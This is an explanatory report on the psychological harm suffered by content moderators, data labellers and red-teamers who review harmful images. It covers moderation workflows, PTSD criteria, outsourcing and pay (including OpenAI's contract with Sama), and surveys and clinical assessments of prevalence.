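# Psychological harm to the people who review harmful images, and what image generators add to it

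## What do image reviewers do, and what counts as psychological injury from looking?

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and the law, and removing what breaks them. Software does much of this work and people do the rest. For some of them, an ordinary shift includes pictures of killings, sexual violence and the abuse of children. *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* (Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo) puts the number of paid content moderators at over 100,000 worldwide, spread across technology companies, charities and contractors. That figure is rough and old. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) traces an estimate of the same size back to 2014.

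Image reviewers are paid to look at images that may be harmful. Moderators are the best known. Data labellers sort images into categories so that a model can learn to recognise, for example, graphic violence. Analysts grade abuse material for the police or for reporting centres. Testers try to get harmful pictures out of image generators, which are models that produce new pictures from written descriptions.

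### From flag to decision

When an Instagram user reports a photograph as violent, software has almost certainly checked it already, because Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, runs automated checks when people post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes two steps. First, a model called a classifier scores how likely the image is to belong to a category such as graphic violence. Then a separate system uses that score to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A user's report doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the photograph, because Meta lets the software decide alone when it can analyse the reported post.

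If the case is less clear, the photograph joins a queue, which Meta ranks by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Moderators used to work mostly through users' reports, many of them about harmless posts. Now software clears more of the easy cases, and moderators get what Meta calls "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content". This makes sense for the platform, but it may mean that moderators see fewer images in total and a larger share that are hard to look at.

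A moderator opens a photograph and decides whether it stays up. Meta's *How review teams work* gives adult nudity that the software missed as an example of a post that needs only a glance. Other posts depend on context, and the moderator can pass those to a specialist. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators usually have roughly 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. The next item appears as soon as they decide. Managers audit the results, and Spence and colleagues report that moderators are expected to agree with a manager or quality assessor 95 per cent of the time. Each decision also becomes training data for the classifier, so content moderators are in effect data labellers too.

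Meta last updated its descriptions of human review in November 2024, and has since shifted more of the work to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would soon rely less on outside firms. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

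### Images that nobody should have to see twice

For illegal images that someone has already identified, platforms can use hash matching, which is more certain than a classifier's estimate. Software computes a digital fingerprint (a "hash") of each uploaded file and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A match means that the uploaded file is identical or very similar to a known one.

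Jasper (2022) writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that about 90 per cent of the imagery Google reported at that time matched known material. People still view some of this known material, because Google's staff check every purported CSAM hash that arrives from outside before it enters the company's system, and reviewers help to confirm matches. A classifier flags new imagery that resembles confirmed material, and a specialist team looks at every piece before Google reports it.

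Google says that hash matching and machine learning detected 99.57 per cent of the content it reported in the second half of 2025. The same caution applies to this more recent figure, because it doesn't measure how much of that content a person then opened.

A person also has to view a file before its fingerprint, or hash, can be useful. At NCMEC, the US centre that receives these reports, analysts view files and label them by type of content and the child's apparent age before the centre adds a hash, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. Copies of the same file then need far less human review.

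### Where an image generator needs people to look

An image generator's developer may need people to view harmful images at four points, even though the generator has no feed of users' posts.

The earliest review work comes before the model exists. Developers train image generators on very large collections of pictures, and a developer that wants to exclude violent or sexual images can use a classifier to find them. The classifier learns from labelled examples, which data labellers may have to label. Developers may need labellers again for the output filter, a classifier that checks each picture the model makes and blocks harmful ones. The work is similar, though some of the pictures may now be synthetic.

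Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output before the public can. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which testers play a malicious user, draw out a harmful response, document what they saw and how dangerous it could be, and begin again. The paper covers generative AI in general, including text. Unlike moderators, who are given items from a queue, red-teamers have to think up the next one themselves.

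The last point is after release, when users type prompts, upload pictures for the model to alter and receive its output. A filter can flag any of these and send it to a human reviewer. This stage is most like ordinary content moderation. In a paper on child safety in its AI products, Google describes the combination of hash matching, classifiers and trained reviewers that it already uses on its platforms. Hash matching can catch a known image that a user uploads, but it is little help with a picture the model has just made, because no earlier copy exists to match.

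### The names for the injury

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has the strictest definition. The American Psychiatric Association set out the current form in 2013, in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, and *Highlights of Changes from DSM-IV to DSM-5* reprints the criteria. The person must have had exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence; this is criterion A. The person must also have symptoms of four kinds:

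- at least one form of intrusion, such as unwanted memories, nightmares or flashbacks
- avoidance of reminders, whether thoughts or places and people
- at least two changes in belief or mood, for example persistent guilt, detachment from others or a conviction that nobody can be trusted
- at least two signs of heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or being easily startled

The symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or get in the way of work or social life. They must not be the result of drugs or another illness.

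An intrusive memory is an unwanted image or thought of something seen that comes to mind involuntarily. It can be a symptom of PTSD, but many people have intrusive memories without any disorder. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes a standard experiment in which healthy volunteers watch a distressing film, such as footage of the aftermath of real car crashes, and keep a diary for the following week. Most record at least one intrusive memory, and the average across 16 studies and 458 people was five or six. A moderator who keeps remembering a picture against their will for several days is reacting much as most people would.

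Secondary traumatic stress means symptoms like those of PTSD in someone who was exposed to the trauma indirectly, through a victim's account or a recording. Woodhams and Duran call the two sets of symptoms similar or almost identical, and consider DSM-5 to have made secondary traumatic stress part of PTSD. The two definitions don't match exactly, because DSM-5 requires indirect exposure to the details of an event to be repeated or extreme, while specialists in secondary traumatic stress hold that the condition can follow exposure that is neither.

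Burnout, by contrast, is emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of achieving little. It builds up over time, and targets and monitoring could cause it even in an employee who never sees a violent image. Two related terms blur this distinction. Spence and colleagues use "vicarious trauma" for trauma symptoms accompanied by a changed view of oneself and the world, and note that many writers treat "compassion fatigue" as burnout and secondary traumatic stress combined. They acknowledge that people use these terms more or less interchangeably, which makes studies hard to compare.

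Pendse and colleagues take the term "moral injury" from research on war veterans, where it means the guilt or shame that can follow from committing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. It can occur without fear. A red-teamer who has spent the day writing in the voice of an abuser might suffer it over what he or she did, apart from what appeared on the screen. A moderator might suffer it over a child whom nobody seems to have helped, since moderators often don't learn what happens after they pass a case on.

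In practice, these conditions overlap. Spence and Bifulco (2023), in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, report interviews with 11 moderators whose work included CSAM. The effects included intrusive thoughts in situations that resembled what they had seen at work, avoidance of children, anxiety, detachment and cynicism. Intrusive thoughts and avoidance are characteristic of PTSD and secondary traumatic stress, and cynicism is characteristic of burnout. The interviews describe how moderators experience these symptoms, but the sample is too small to show how common they are, and the accounts don't establish a diagnosis.

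### Why the same picture counts at work and not at home

A person can meet Criterion A for PTSD in four ways: living through a traumatic event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, or, under A4, having repeated or extreme exposure to "aversive details" of traumatic events. The manual's examples of A4 are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who keep encountering the details of child abuse. A note excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures "unless this exposure is work related". Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the later text revision keeps this exception.

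A moderator who reviews footage of shootings for work can qualify for a PTSD diagnosis through that exposure, but a teenager who comes across the same footage while scrolling can't, however bad the symptoms. Friedman makes the same distinction in *PTSD History and overview*, where televised images of the attacks of 11 September 2001 don't count as a traumatic event for the viewer but repeated professional exposure to gruesome consequences can.

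The evidence doesn't suggest that images harm only people who are paid to view them. *First steps in using machine learning on fMRI data* cites research in which people who had watched news coverage of terrorist attacks for long hours scored higher on trauma symptom scales a month later and, in other studies, two to three years later. People who were already distressed may have watched more, so the footage needn't be the only cause. According to *DSM-5 and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, there is no clear boundary between events that produce PTSD and those that don't. The group that drafted the criteria kept the definition narrow because it judged that PTSD mostly follows "intensely stressful" events. The work-only rule is probably best read as part of that effort, rather than as a finding about the effects of images.

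The published wording doesn't make clear whether a year of looking at wholly synthetic images would count. Criterion A refers to "actual or threatened" death, injury or sexual violence, and A4 concerns the details of traumatic events, but a wholly synthetic image records no event. A reviewer also may not always know whether an image is synthetic.

### How watching can teach fear

People can learn that something is dangerous by watching it hurt someone else. In the experiments that *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* reviews, a volunteer watches another person receive an electric shock paired with a blue square, and later sees the square themselves. Brain scans show activity in the amygdala, which is central to learning fear, and in connected regions, consistent with what happens when people receive the shocks themselves. *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational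 learning* reports two experiments in which healthy participants learned from others' experience much as they would from their own, whether or not the threat was predictable.

Learning fear by observation is usually useful. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, give the example of someone who avoids a badly designed road junction after seeing a crash there on television. They apply the idea to moderators but note that learning fear this way is generally less likely than direct physical danger to lead to lasting illness. Seeing a blue square in a laboratory is also very different from seeing thousands of images of real suffering.

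Learned fear explains dread better than it explains why a particular picture keeps coming back. To explain the recurring images, Woodhams and Duran adapt a theory of PTSD by the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark. In that theory, a traumatic memory causes trouble when the mind stores it as raw sights and sounds without properly connecting it to the person's life story. Small resemblances then trigger the memory and make a past danger feel present. Reviewers may be prone to this because they were never at the event, so the memory doesn't fit naturally among their own. For example, a night out at a club with friends can bring back the case for an analyst who has worked on a nightclub assault. On this account, a heavy caseload would make matters worse because each case adds another memory, more possible triggers and more apparent proof that nowhere is safe.

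The model contains a disagreement that matters for how reviewers work. Ehlers and Clark's theory implies that thinking hard about the meaning of the material should protect the viewer. Other memory research suggests the opposite, because closer engagement stores more detail and so creates more triggers. Nobody has tested which is right for reviewers. Woodhams and Duran present their model as a set of predictions, and much of its supporting evidence comes from people who experienced trauma directly.

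### A high score is not a diagnosis

Most research on reviewers relies on questionnaires. Each has a screening cut-off, a score above which a disorder is probable. But a diagnosis requires a trained interviewer to establish what the person was exposed to, ask about each symptom and check the answers against the full criteria.

Gauthier and colleagues assessed 19 content moderators in the Seattle area for PTSD using both a questionnaire and interviews. Five scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, while one met the criteria for current PTSD in the interviews. A separate interview about their whole lives found that two had met the criteria at some point. In a comparison group of 26 technology-support workers and data labellers, whose jobs were not expected to involve distressing material, about 15 per cent scored above the cut-off and the interviewers diagnosed none with PTSD.

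Part of the gap may come from what each method counted. The questionnaire covered trauma of any kind over a lifetime, so a car accident or a violent childhood could raise a score. The interviewers asked specifically about exposure through moderation, and they recorded a qualifying trauma for only one member of the comparison group, although 17 had reported one on the questionnaire. Relying on the questionnaire could therefore lead researchers to attribute distress to the job when it began elsewhere, while the interview, if it was confined to work, would miss PTSD from other causes. With 19 moderators, one person also changes the rate by about five percentage points.

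Screening percentages also depend on which group is the denominator. In the same researchers' survey of 166 moderators outside the United States, 43 scored above the PTSD cut-off. The paper gives this as both 25.9 per cent of all participants and 47.8 per cent of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma.

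## Who employs the reviewers, and how is the work paid and controlled?

Most people who review images for a large platform work for an outsourcing firm, which hires, manages and pays them under a contract with the platform. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct, platforms find their moderators "almost exclusively through outsourcing firms". AI developers also use outsourcing firms, sometimes the same ones, for data labelling.

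### Platform, outsourcing firm, reviewer

A moderator in Barcelona may work under three companies. TikTok outsources moderation work there to a local firm, Majorel, which the French group TP (formerly Teleperformance) has owned since 2023, according to La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026). Meta used CCC Barcelona Digital Services, the local arm of the Canadian company Telus.

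The large outsourcing firms often serve competing platforms. Telus has moderated for both Meta and TikTok, and Teleperformance does so in Africa. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says a few big firms in the European industry have bought out their rivals. A moderator who resigns over conditions may therefore find that the next local employer belongs to the same group or checks posts for the same platform.

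The business took shape in Africa in 2019, when Facebook hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a base in Nairobi. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sama recruited moderators across sub-Saharan Africa and moved them to Kenya. Sama soon did most of Facebook's moderation for the continent. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one recruit who had taught science to university students in his home country.

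Platforms employ some reviewers themselves, and this seems to improve the reviewers' access to mental health support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), a British non-profit newsroom, interviewed moderators in several countries and found that those who could get high-quality support whenever they needed it were generally direct employees in the United Kingdom and the United States.

For all other reviewers, much depends on a contract they are not party to, and even a court may have trouble seeing it. In November 2026, Catalonia's High Court paused its ruling on the dismissal of 2,000 Barcelona moderators while it asked Meta for the complete contract with the subcontractor, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026).

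The companies' public statements only partly show who decides what. The outsourcing firm sets wages, which it pays out of its fee from the technology company. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), Facebook says it requires its partners to "provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support", but it gives no figure. The outsourcing firm also arranges counselling. Meta told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in a 2025 report carried by BusinessWorld, that it audits its contractors to check that they provide the on-site support it requires. Either the platform or the outsourcing firm may impose the secrecy agreements that forbid reviewers to discuss the material they see.

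It is harder to trace who is responsible for quotas. A manager at the firm usually enforces them, but the platform decides how much material goes into the queue, so it can create pressure to work faster without setting a quota itself.

### What OpenAI paid and what the workers received

OpenAI's contracts with Sama show how money passes from an AI company through a contractor to the workers. Perrigo, a reporter for TIME, reviewed hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. The contracts covered text, so the data labellers read descriptions of violence and abuse. Few comparable figures are public for image work.

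OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognise sexual abuse, hate speech and violence in writing. It planned to use it to check ChatGPT's answers and to remove such passages from the training data of later models. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three labelling contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and that November it began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject.

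OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. By TIME's account, junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and $1.44 if they beat every target. Senior labellers who checked other people's work could reach $2. The junior labellers' basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then worth $170. They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed.

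Sama disputed this and said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. Even Sama's lowest figure is slightly above the most a junior labeller could earn by TIME's calculation. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, although minimum wages are normally stated before tax.

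The hourly fee that OpenAI paid is a poor guide to what the labellers earned. They took home between 11 and 16 per cent of it on TIME's figures, and between 12 and 30 per cent on Sama's. Sama said the fee also had to cover premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the rest wasn't all profit.

### Seventy passages a day, or 250

Three of the workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Without breaks, a labeller would have nearly eight minutes for each passage at 70 a shift, and a little over two minutes at 250. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read 1,000 words, so labellers could meet the highest quota only if they skimmed or most passages were short.

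OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. If that is true, Sama set the quota, whichever figure is correct.

The companies and the workers also disagree about counselling. All four workers said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to get through more work. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said the claim about group sessions was incorrect, and that licensed therapists offered both kinds and were available at any time.

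Both accounts could be partly true, since a therapist may be available all day while a labeller with 200 passages to finish can't spare an hour to see one. OpenAI replied that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out without penalty, which suggests that OpenAI was somewhat removed from daily practice. The pay figures draw on documents as well as interviews, but the evidence on quotas and counselling is mostly conflicting statements from four anonymous workers and their employer.

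### Kenya, India, the Philippines, Colombia and Spain

Nobody has asked reviewers in all five countries the same questions. The evidence ranges from an academic survey to interviews with one or two people, and much of it comes from researchers and campaigners who were looking for bad conditions. We can use it to roughly compare the problems workers report, but not to rank the countries.

Kenya has the most detailed research. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, many of whom worked in East Africa, and interviewed 15 of them. The interviewees complained of poor pay, hostile workplaces and wellness programmes that didn't help. Migrant moderators also had expired work permits. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, and people with grievances may be more likely to join such groups or to answer.

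In India, some reviewers now work from home. The Guardian's February 2026 report on women who review abusive material to train AI, quoted in Briefly's *In the end, you feel blank*, describes one of them, Monsumi Murmu. She works on the veranda of her family's house, one of the few places with a mobile signal, and views up to 800 videos and images on an average day. If she works for eight hours, that is one every 36 seconds. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* puts her pay at roughly 20,000 rupees a month, a little over $200, which is close to what Sama's junior labellers earned in Nairobi four years earlier.

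Women make up half or more of this workforce, according to The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, and online advertisements promise them "easy" and flexible jobs. An applicant could accept one without knowing what the work involves. The Guardian asked eight Indian data-labelling and moderation companies about psychological support, and only two said they provided it (reproduced in Stephens, 2026). Meta says it requires its contractors to offer on-site counselling, but that would do little for someone who works at home on a veranda.

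The same passage quotes the sociologist Milagros Miceli, who says she has yet to see evidence of moderators escaping psychological harm and compares the job to "any lethal industry". Miceli knows the work well and is one of Abdelkadir's co-authors. But if harm means a diagnosable illness, her claim goes further than the clinical evidence, because few of the moderators Gauthier and colleagues interviewed had PTSD.

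The broadest recent source on the Philippines and Colombia is *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, a report for which the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in those two countries and Kenya. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) summarises its findings, including PTSD, drug or alcohol dependency and the obstruction of unions. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, a commentary from the human rights institute IHRB, describes these as breaches of international standards on fair wages, the right to unionise and protection against forced labour. Interviews like these are good evidence that such problems occur, but they can't show how common the problems are.

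Moderators in the Philippines give accounts similar to those from elsewhere. One, who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with the employer, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that they slept about four hours a night instead of seven. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that authorities in Colombia, where Teleperformance moderates for TikTok, have investigated allegations of low pay, traumatic conditions and union-busting.

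Spain is the richest of the five countries, and its unions negotiated a redundancy package when Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona, but the complaints there are much the same. A Belgian woman who had moderated TikTok videos for Majorel told La Brèche that she rarely left home and was still taking antidepressants two years after losing the job. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that more than half of the workers Telus dismissed had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin.

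Some of the evidence about outsourcing firms is positive. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Spence and DeMarco in which 60.6 per cent of moderators at an Asian outsourcing firm said that its wellness service made them feel valued or heard. This doesn't show that the moderators got better, but it suggests that firms differ and that some workers welcome what their employer provides.

Telus and Meta told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that employees' well-being was a top priority and that they should have access to healthcare support around the clock. Telus also estimated that distressing material makes up less than 5 per cent of what its moderators review. Under that estimate, a moderator who checks 1,000 posts in a shift could still see almost 50 distressing ones.

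### Why it is hard to refuse an image or see a therapist

In accounts that Abdelkadir and colleagues collect, moderators in Africa say they work eight to ten hours a day and must decide on every item, however graphic. OpenAI, by contrast, believed that Sama's labellers could decline any task without penalty.

Workers who are allowed to refuse explicit material can lose money by doing so. At Sama, junior labellers earned a basic salary of $170 and a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit content, so almost 30 per cent of their pay before commission depended on continuing that work. Sama ended the OpenAI work early, in part because of a separate pilot that involved collecting images. Managers told the labellers that the company didn't want to expose them to such content again. One labeller recalled answering, "For us, it was a way to provide for our families." Most moved to lower-paid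 work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

Despite that answer, all four people Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. A worker's willingness to continue is therefore poor evidence that he or she is coping. The same is true of migrant moderators, who may risk losing both their wages and their right to stay in the country if they resign.

A reviewer's job is also only as secure as the client's contract with the outsourcing firm. After Meta ended its contract in Barcelona, it said it had moved the work to other locations. Workers elsewhere can infer that their work may be moved too if their site becomes expensive or troublesome. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) also mentions uncertainty about contracts, in a city where TikTok's parent company has its own office.

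TikTok moderators at Telus in Turkey told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they had to see the company psychologist during their "wellness breaks", which were set aside for recovering from the material. Berfin Sirin Tunc, a Telus moderator in Turkey, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that when someone stays away too long, the team leader asks where they are and says that the queue of videos is growing. Others said they were advised to count numbers or do breathing exercises.

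Complaining as a group also carries risk. Fifteen workers in Turkey are suing Telus, alleging that it dismissed them for organising a union and attending protests. Telus replied that it respects the right to organise, and cited a Turkish labour ministry report that found the dismissals were for performance and could not establish a link to the union. Even on that account, a moderator might hesitate to see a therapist during a shift if time away from the queue counts against their performance.

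Secrecy agreements may interfere with treatment outside work. BusinessWorld reports that they stop moderators from discussing exactly what they have seen. A clinician needs to know what that was to diagnose PTSD. Even if an agreement doesn't forbid therapy, a moderator who is unsure what it covers may leave out the details that matter most, or not go at all. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

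Secrecy also limits what researchers can find out. Abdelkadir and colleagues chose not to recruit current Meta moderators in Africa. Journalists had recently revealed the location of Meta's secret new site there, and the researchers feared that the company would closely scrutinise anyone who took part. All 49 Meta moderators in the study had therefore left the job, while the TikTok group included 44 current moderators.

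### Training AI without knowing it

Sama's labellers were openly producing training data. Content moderators produce it too, but they may not know it.

In late November 2026, *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), from the Swiss news site Infosperber, reported that moderators in Barcelona had spent years looking at the worst material on social media. Their work was used to train AI, according to the report, but nobody told them what it was for. A few days later, El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) added that the moderators had worked under strict secrecy and had believed they were tracking fake news.

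Meta publicly describes how human review and automated enforcement work together, and the Data Workers' Inquiry account of TikTok in London says that reviewers' work serves to "equip, correct and train the automated detection systems". The complaint from Barcelona is about consent: people accepted the job, and the images that came with it, without knowing that training these systems was one of its main purposes.

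Believing in the work's purpose can affect how people bear it. "Someone has to do this job and protect social media," Tunc said, and the moderator in the Philippines also spoke of keeping children safe online. Moderators who put up with disturbing images for that reason may feel deceived if they learn that their decisions were also used to train software, particularly if the software then takes over their jobs. This could plausibly add to moral injury, although researchers haven't tested it.

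Data labellers can also come across sensitive images in jobs outside moderation. Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop content moderation and focus on labelling images for computer vision. Three years later, a Swedish investigation found that its workers in Nairobi were reviewing unblurred footage from Meta's smart glasses to train AI. Some of the footage was highly private and intimate, according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. Meta ended the contract, saying that Sama "did not meet our standards", and Sama laid off more than 1,100 people.

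## How common is psychological injury among moderators, and what predicts it?

In surveys, between a quarter and a little over half of content moderators report moderate-to-severe distress. The share with PTSD is much less certain, because published rates run from about 5 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The low figure comes from clinical interviews with 19 moderators in the Seattle area, most of whom earned at least $90,000 a year. The high figure comes from a psychiatrist's assessments of 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya who had joined a lawsuit over the work.

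### Three surveys with the same questionnaire

Spence, Bifulco and three co-authors reported on 11 semi-structured interviews in 2023. The interviews suggested that moderators might be under strain comparable to that of emergency crews and social workers, but they can't show how common psychological injury is.

Ruth Spence and her colleagues at Middlesex University also ran an anonymous online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). They advertised it through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass it on. The main measure was the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself over the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or less is in the non-clinical range, 13 or more is associated with depression, and above 20 means at least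 moderate-to-severe distress.

Of the 188 moderators who completed those ten questions, 53.0 per cent scored in the clinical range, 47.6 per cent scored at the level associated with depression, and 34.6 per cent had moderate-to-severe distress. On a separate scale, 27.4 per cent had low wellbeing, compared with about 15 per cent in community samples.

Later papers give different sample sizes for this survey, with 167 in Gauthier and colleagues and 188 in Pendse and colleagues. In the original, 213 moderators started the survey, 188 completed the distress questions and 167 reached the end. The 53 per cent figure is based on the 188 who completed the distress questions.

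Nobody knows how many moderators saw the link and ignored it. People whom the job had hurt may have been keener to answer, which would push the rates up. To get round this, Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco repeated the survey inside one international company that moderates for the entertainment industry. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, they collected answers from 160 of its roughly 200 moderators, a response rate of 80 per cent. This time 24.4 per cent had moderate-to-severe distress and 33.75 per cent reached the level that goes with depression. (An earlier preprint gave 33.8 and 46.3 per cent, which the published paper replaced.)

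The rates are 10 to 14 percentage points lower than in the open survey. Self-selection may explain some of the gap, but the company's moderators were also younger, more of them were men, and they had been in the job for an average of 21 months rather than 52. They also saw distressing material less often. Low wellbeing was about as common as in the open survey, at 28.8 per cent.

Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved after the move. According to the preprint, the company approved the final manuscript and doesn't want the data shared, so other researchers can't check the analysis.

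Abdelkadir and colleagues used the same questionnaire with their 134 current and former moderators in Africa, and found much higher distress.

| Survey | Who answered | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress | Exposure to distressing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* | 160 staff of one company, mostly in Asia | 24% | 29% daily |
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 online volunteers, many in Europe | 35% | 41% daily |
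| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | 55% | 66% several times a day |

Across the surveys, distress is higher in the groups with more exposure. The images may explain this, but the three groups also differ in pay, job security and how they were recruited.

It is also hard to say how unusual these scores are, because sources give different averages for the general population. Spence and DeMarco's preprint gives an average CORE-10 score of 4.7, and Abdelkadir and colleagues give 9.9. Moderators at the entertainment company averaged 10.7, which is more than twice the first figure but only slightly above the second. The African average of 21.9 is far above both.

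### Five high scores and one diagnosis

The CORE-10 measures general distress, so it can't distinguish PTSD from depression or temporary distress. Gauthier and colleagues used a separate questionnaire for each condition, and added clinical interviews for the Seattle group. Microsoft paid for the research, but the researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis. They collected the data between June 2021 and August 2024, so some participants answered during the pandemic.

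The 166 international moderators worked in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They were 28 years old on average, nearly three-quarters were men, and almost four-fifths earned $30,000 a year or less. About two-thirds had reviewed material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. The Seattle moderators were better paid, and nine in ten had reviewed such material. The comparison group of data labellers and technology-support workers had similar incomes, hours and education.

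| Share above the screening cut-off | 166 international moderators | 19 Seattle moderators | 26 Seattle comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Problem cannabis use | 2.4% | 15.8% | 7.7% |

International moderators averaged 14 points on the PTSD questionnaire, well below the cut-off of 27.5. The high rates reflect a minority with severe symptoms alongside many people with few or none.

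The researchers compared these percentages with rates in the general population, where at most 8.4 per cent of people have PTSD in a given year and 10.4 per cent have major depression. This probably makes moderators look worse off than they are, because the population figures count people with a disorder, while the moderators' figures count people with high questionnaire scores. The comparison workers are a better guide. Almost a third of them also scored above the depression cut-off, and their scores did not differ significantly from the moderators' on either the PTSD or the depression questionnaire. They also drank more than the moderators did. However, the researchers acknowledge that customer support is stressful too, so comparing moderators with this group may understate the harm that moderation adds.

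The 5.3 per cent rate from the clinical interviews is based on one diagnosis of current PTSD among 19 moderators. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 26 per cent. The interval is valid only if the 19 were a random sample of moderators, which they weren't.

Two of the paper's most striking comparisons need similar care. In the first, interviewers rated the severity of PTSD symptoms on a scale that goes up to 80. Moderators averaged 5.6 and comparison workers averaged 0.04, which is statistically a very large difference. But interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they recorded such a trauma for only one comparison worker, so the other 25 counted as zero whatever their symptoms.

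The paper's abstract also highlights an eightfold risk of a current mood disorder. Three of the 19 moderators had one, compared with none of the 26 comparison workers. A ratio can't be calculated by dividing by zero, so its size depends on the number substituted for the zero. Using 0.5 gives a ratio of about eight, and using 1 gives about four. The researchers report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with so few cases. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives p = 0.07. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly.

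Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 others. The job could have contributed to this difference, but the lifetime figures also include any episodes that began before someone became a moderator.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023. Of the 185 people in a legal claim, 144 volunteered for assessment, and he classed 81 per cent of those volunteers as having severe PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The moderators' lawyers filed his reports with a Nairobi court in December 2024.

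One of the medical records describes a moderator who woke in cold sweats from nightmares about the material and had flashbacks and paranoia. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes Kanyanya's affidavit, which says many of the moderators were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped the work. They told him they had reviewed graphic content for eight and sometimes ten hours a day.

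This evidence is stronger than a survey in that a senior psychiatrist examined the moderators, but it is weaker in other ways. The press accounts don't say which interview or scoring method he used, and he had no comparison group. The moderators knew that the results would support a claim in which each was asking for 50 million Kenyan shillings for mental distress. Even without lying, someone who has spent months preparing a case may search their memory harder for symptoms and be surer of the cause. The moderators had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants who described crowded shared housing and trouble with work permits, all of which may have added to their distress.

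However, self-selection alone can't explain the result. By Kanyanya's count, about 117 people had severe PTSD. If none of the 41 claimants who didn't volunteer had it, the rate among claimants would still be 63 per cent. Sama made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023. Even if every claimant came from that group and only those 117 had severe PTSD, the rate would be 45 per cent. So a sceptic has to doubt the diagnoses or their cause, not just how people came forward.

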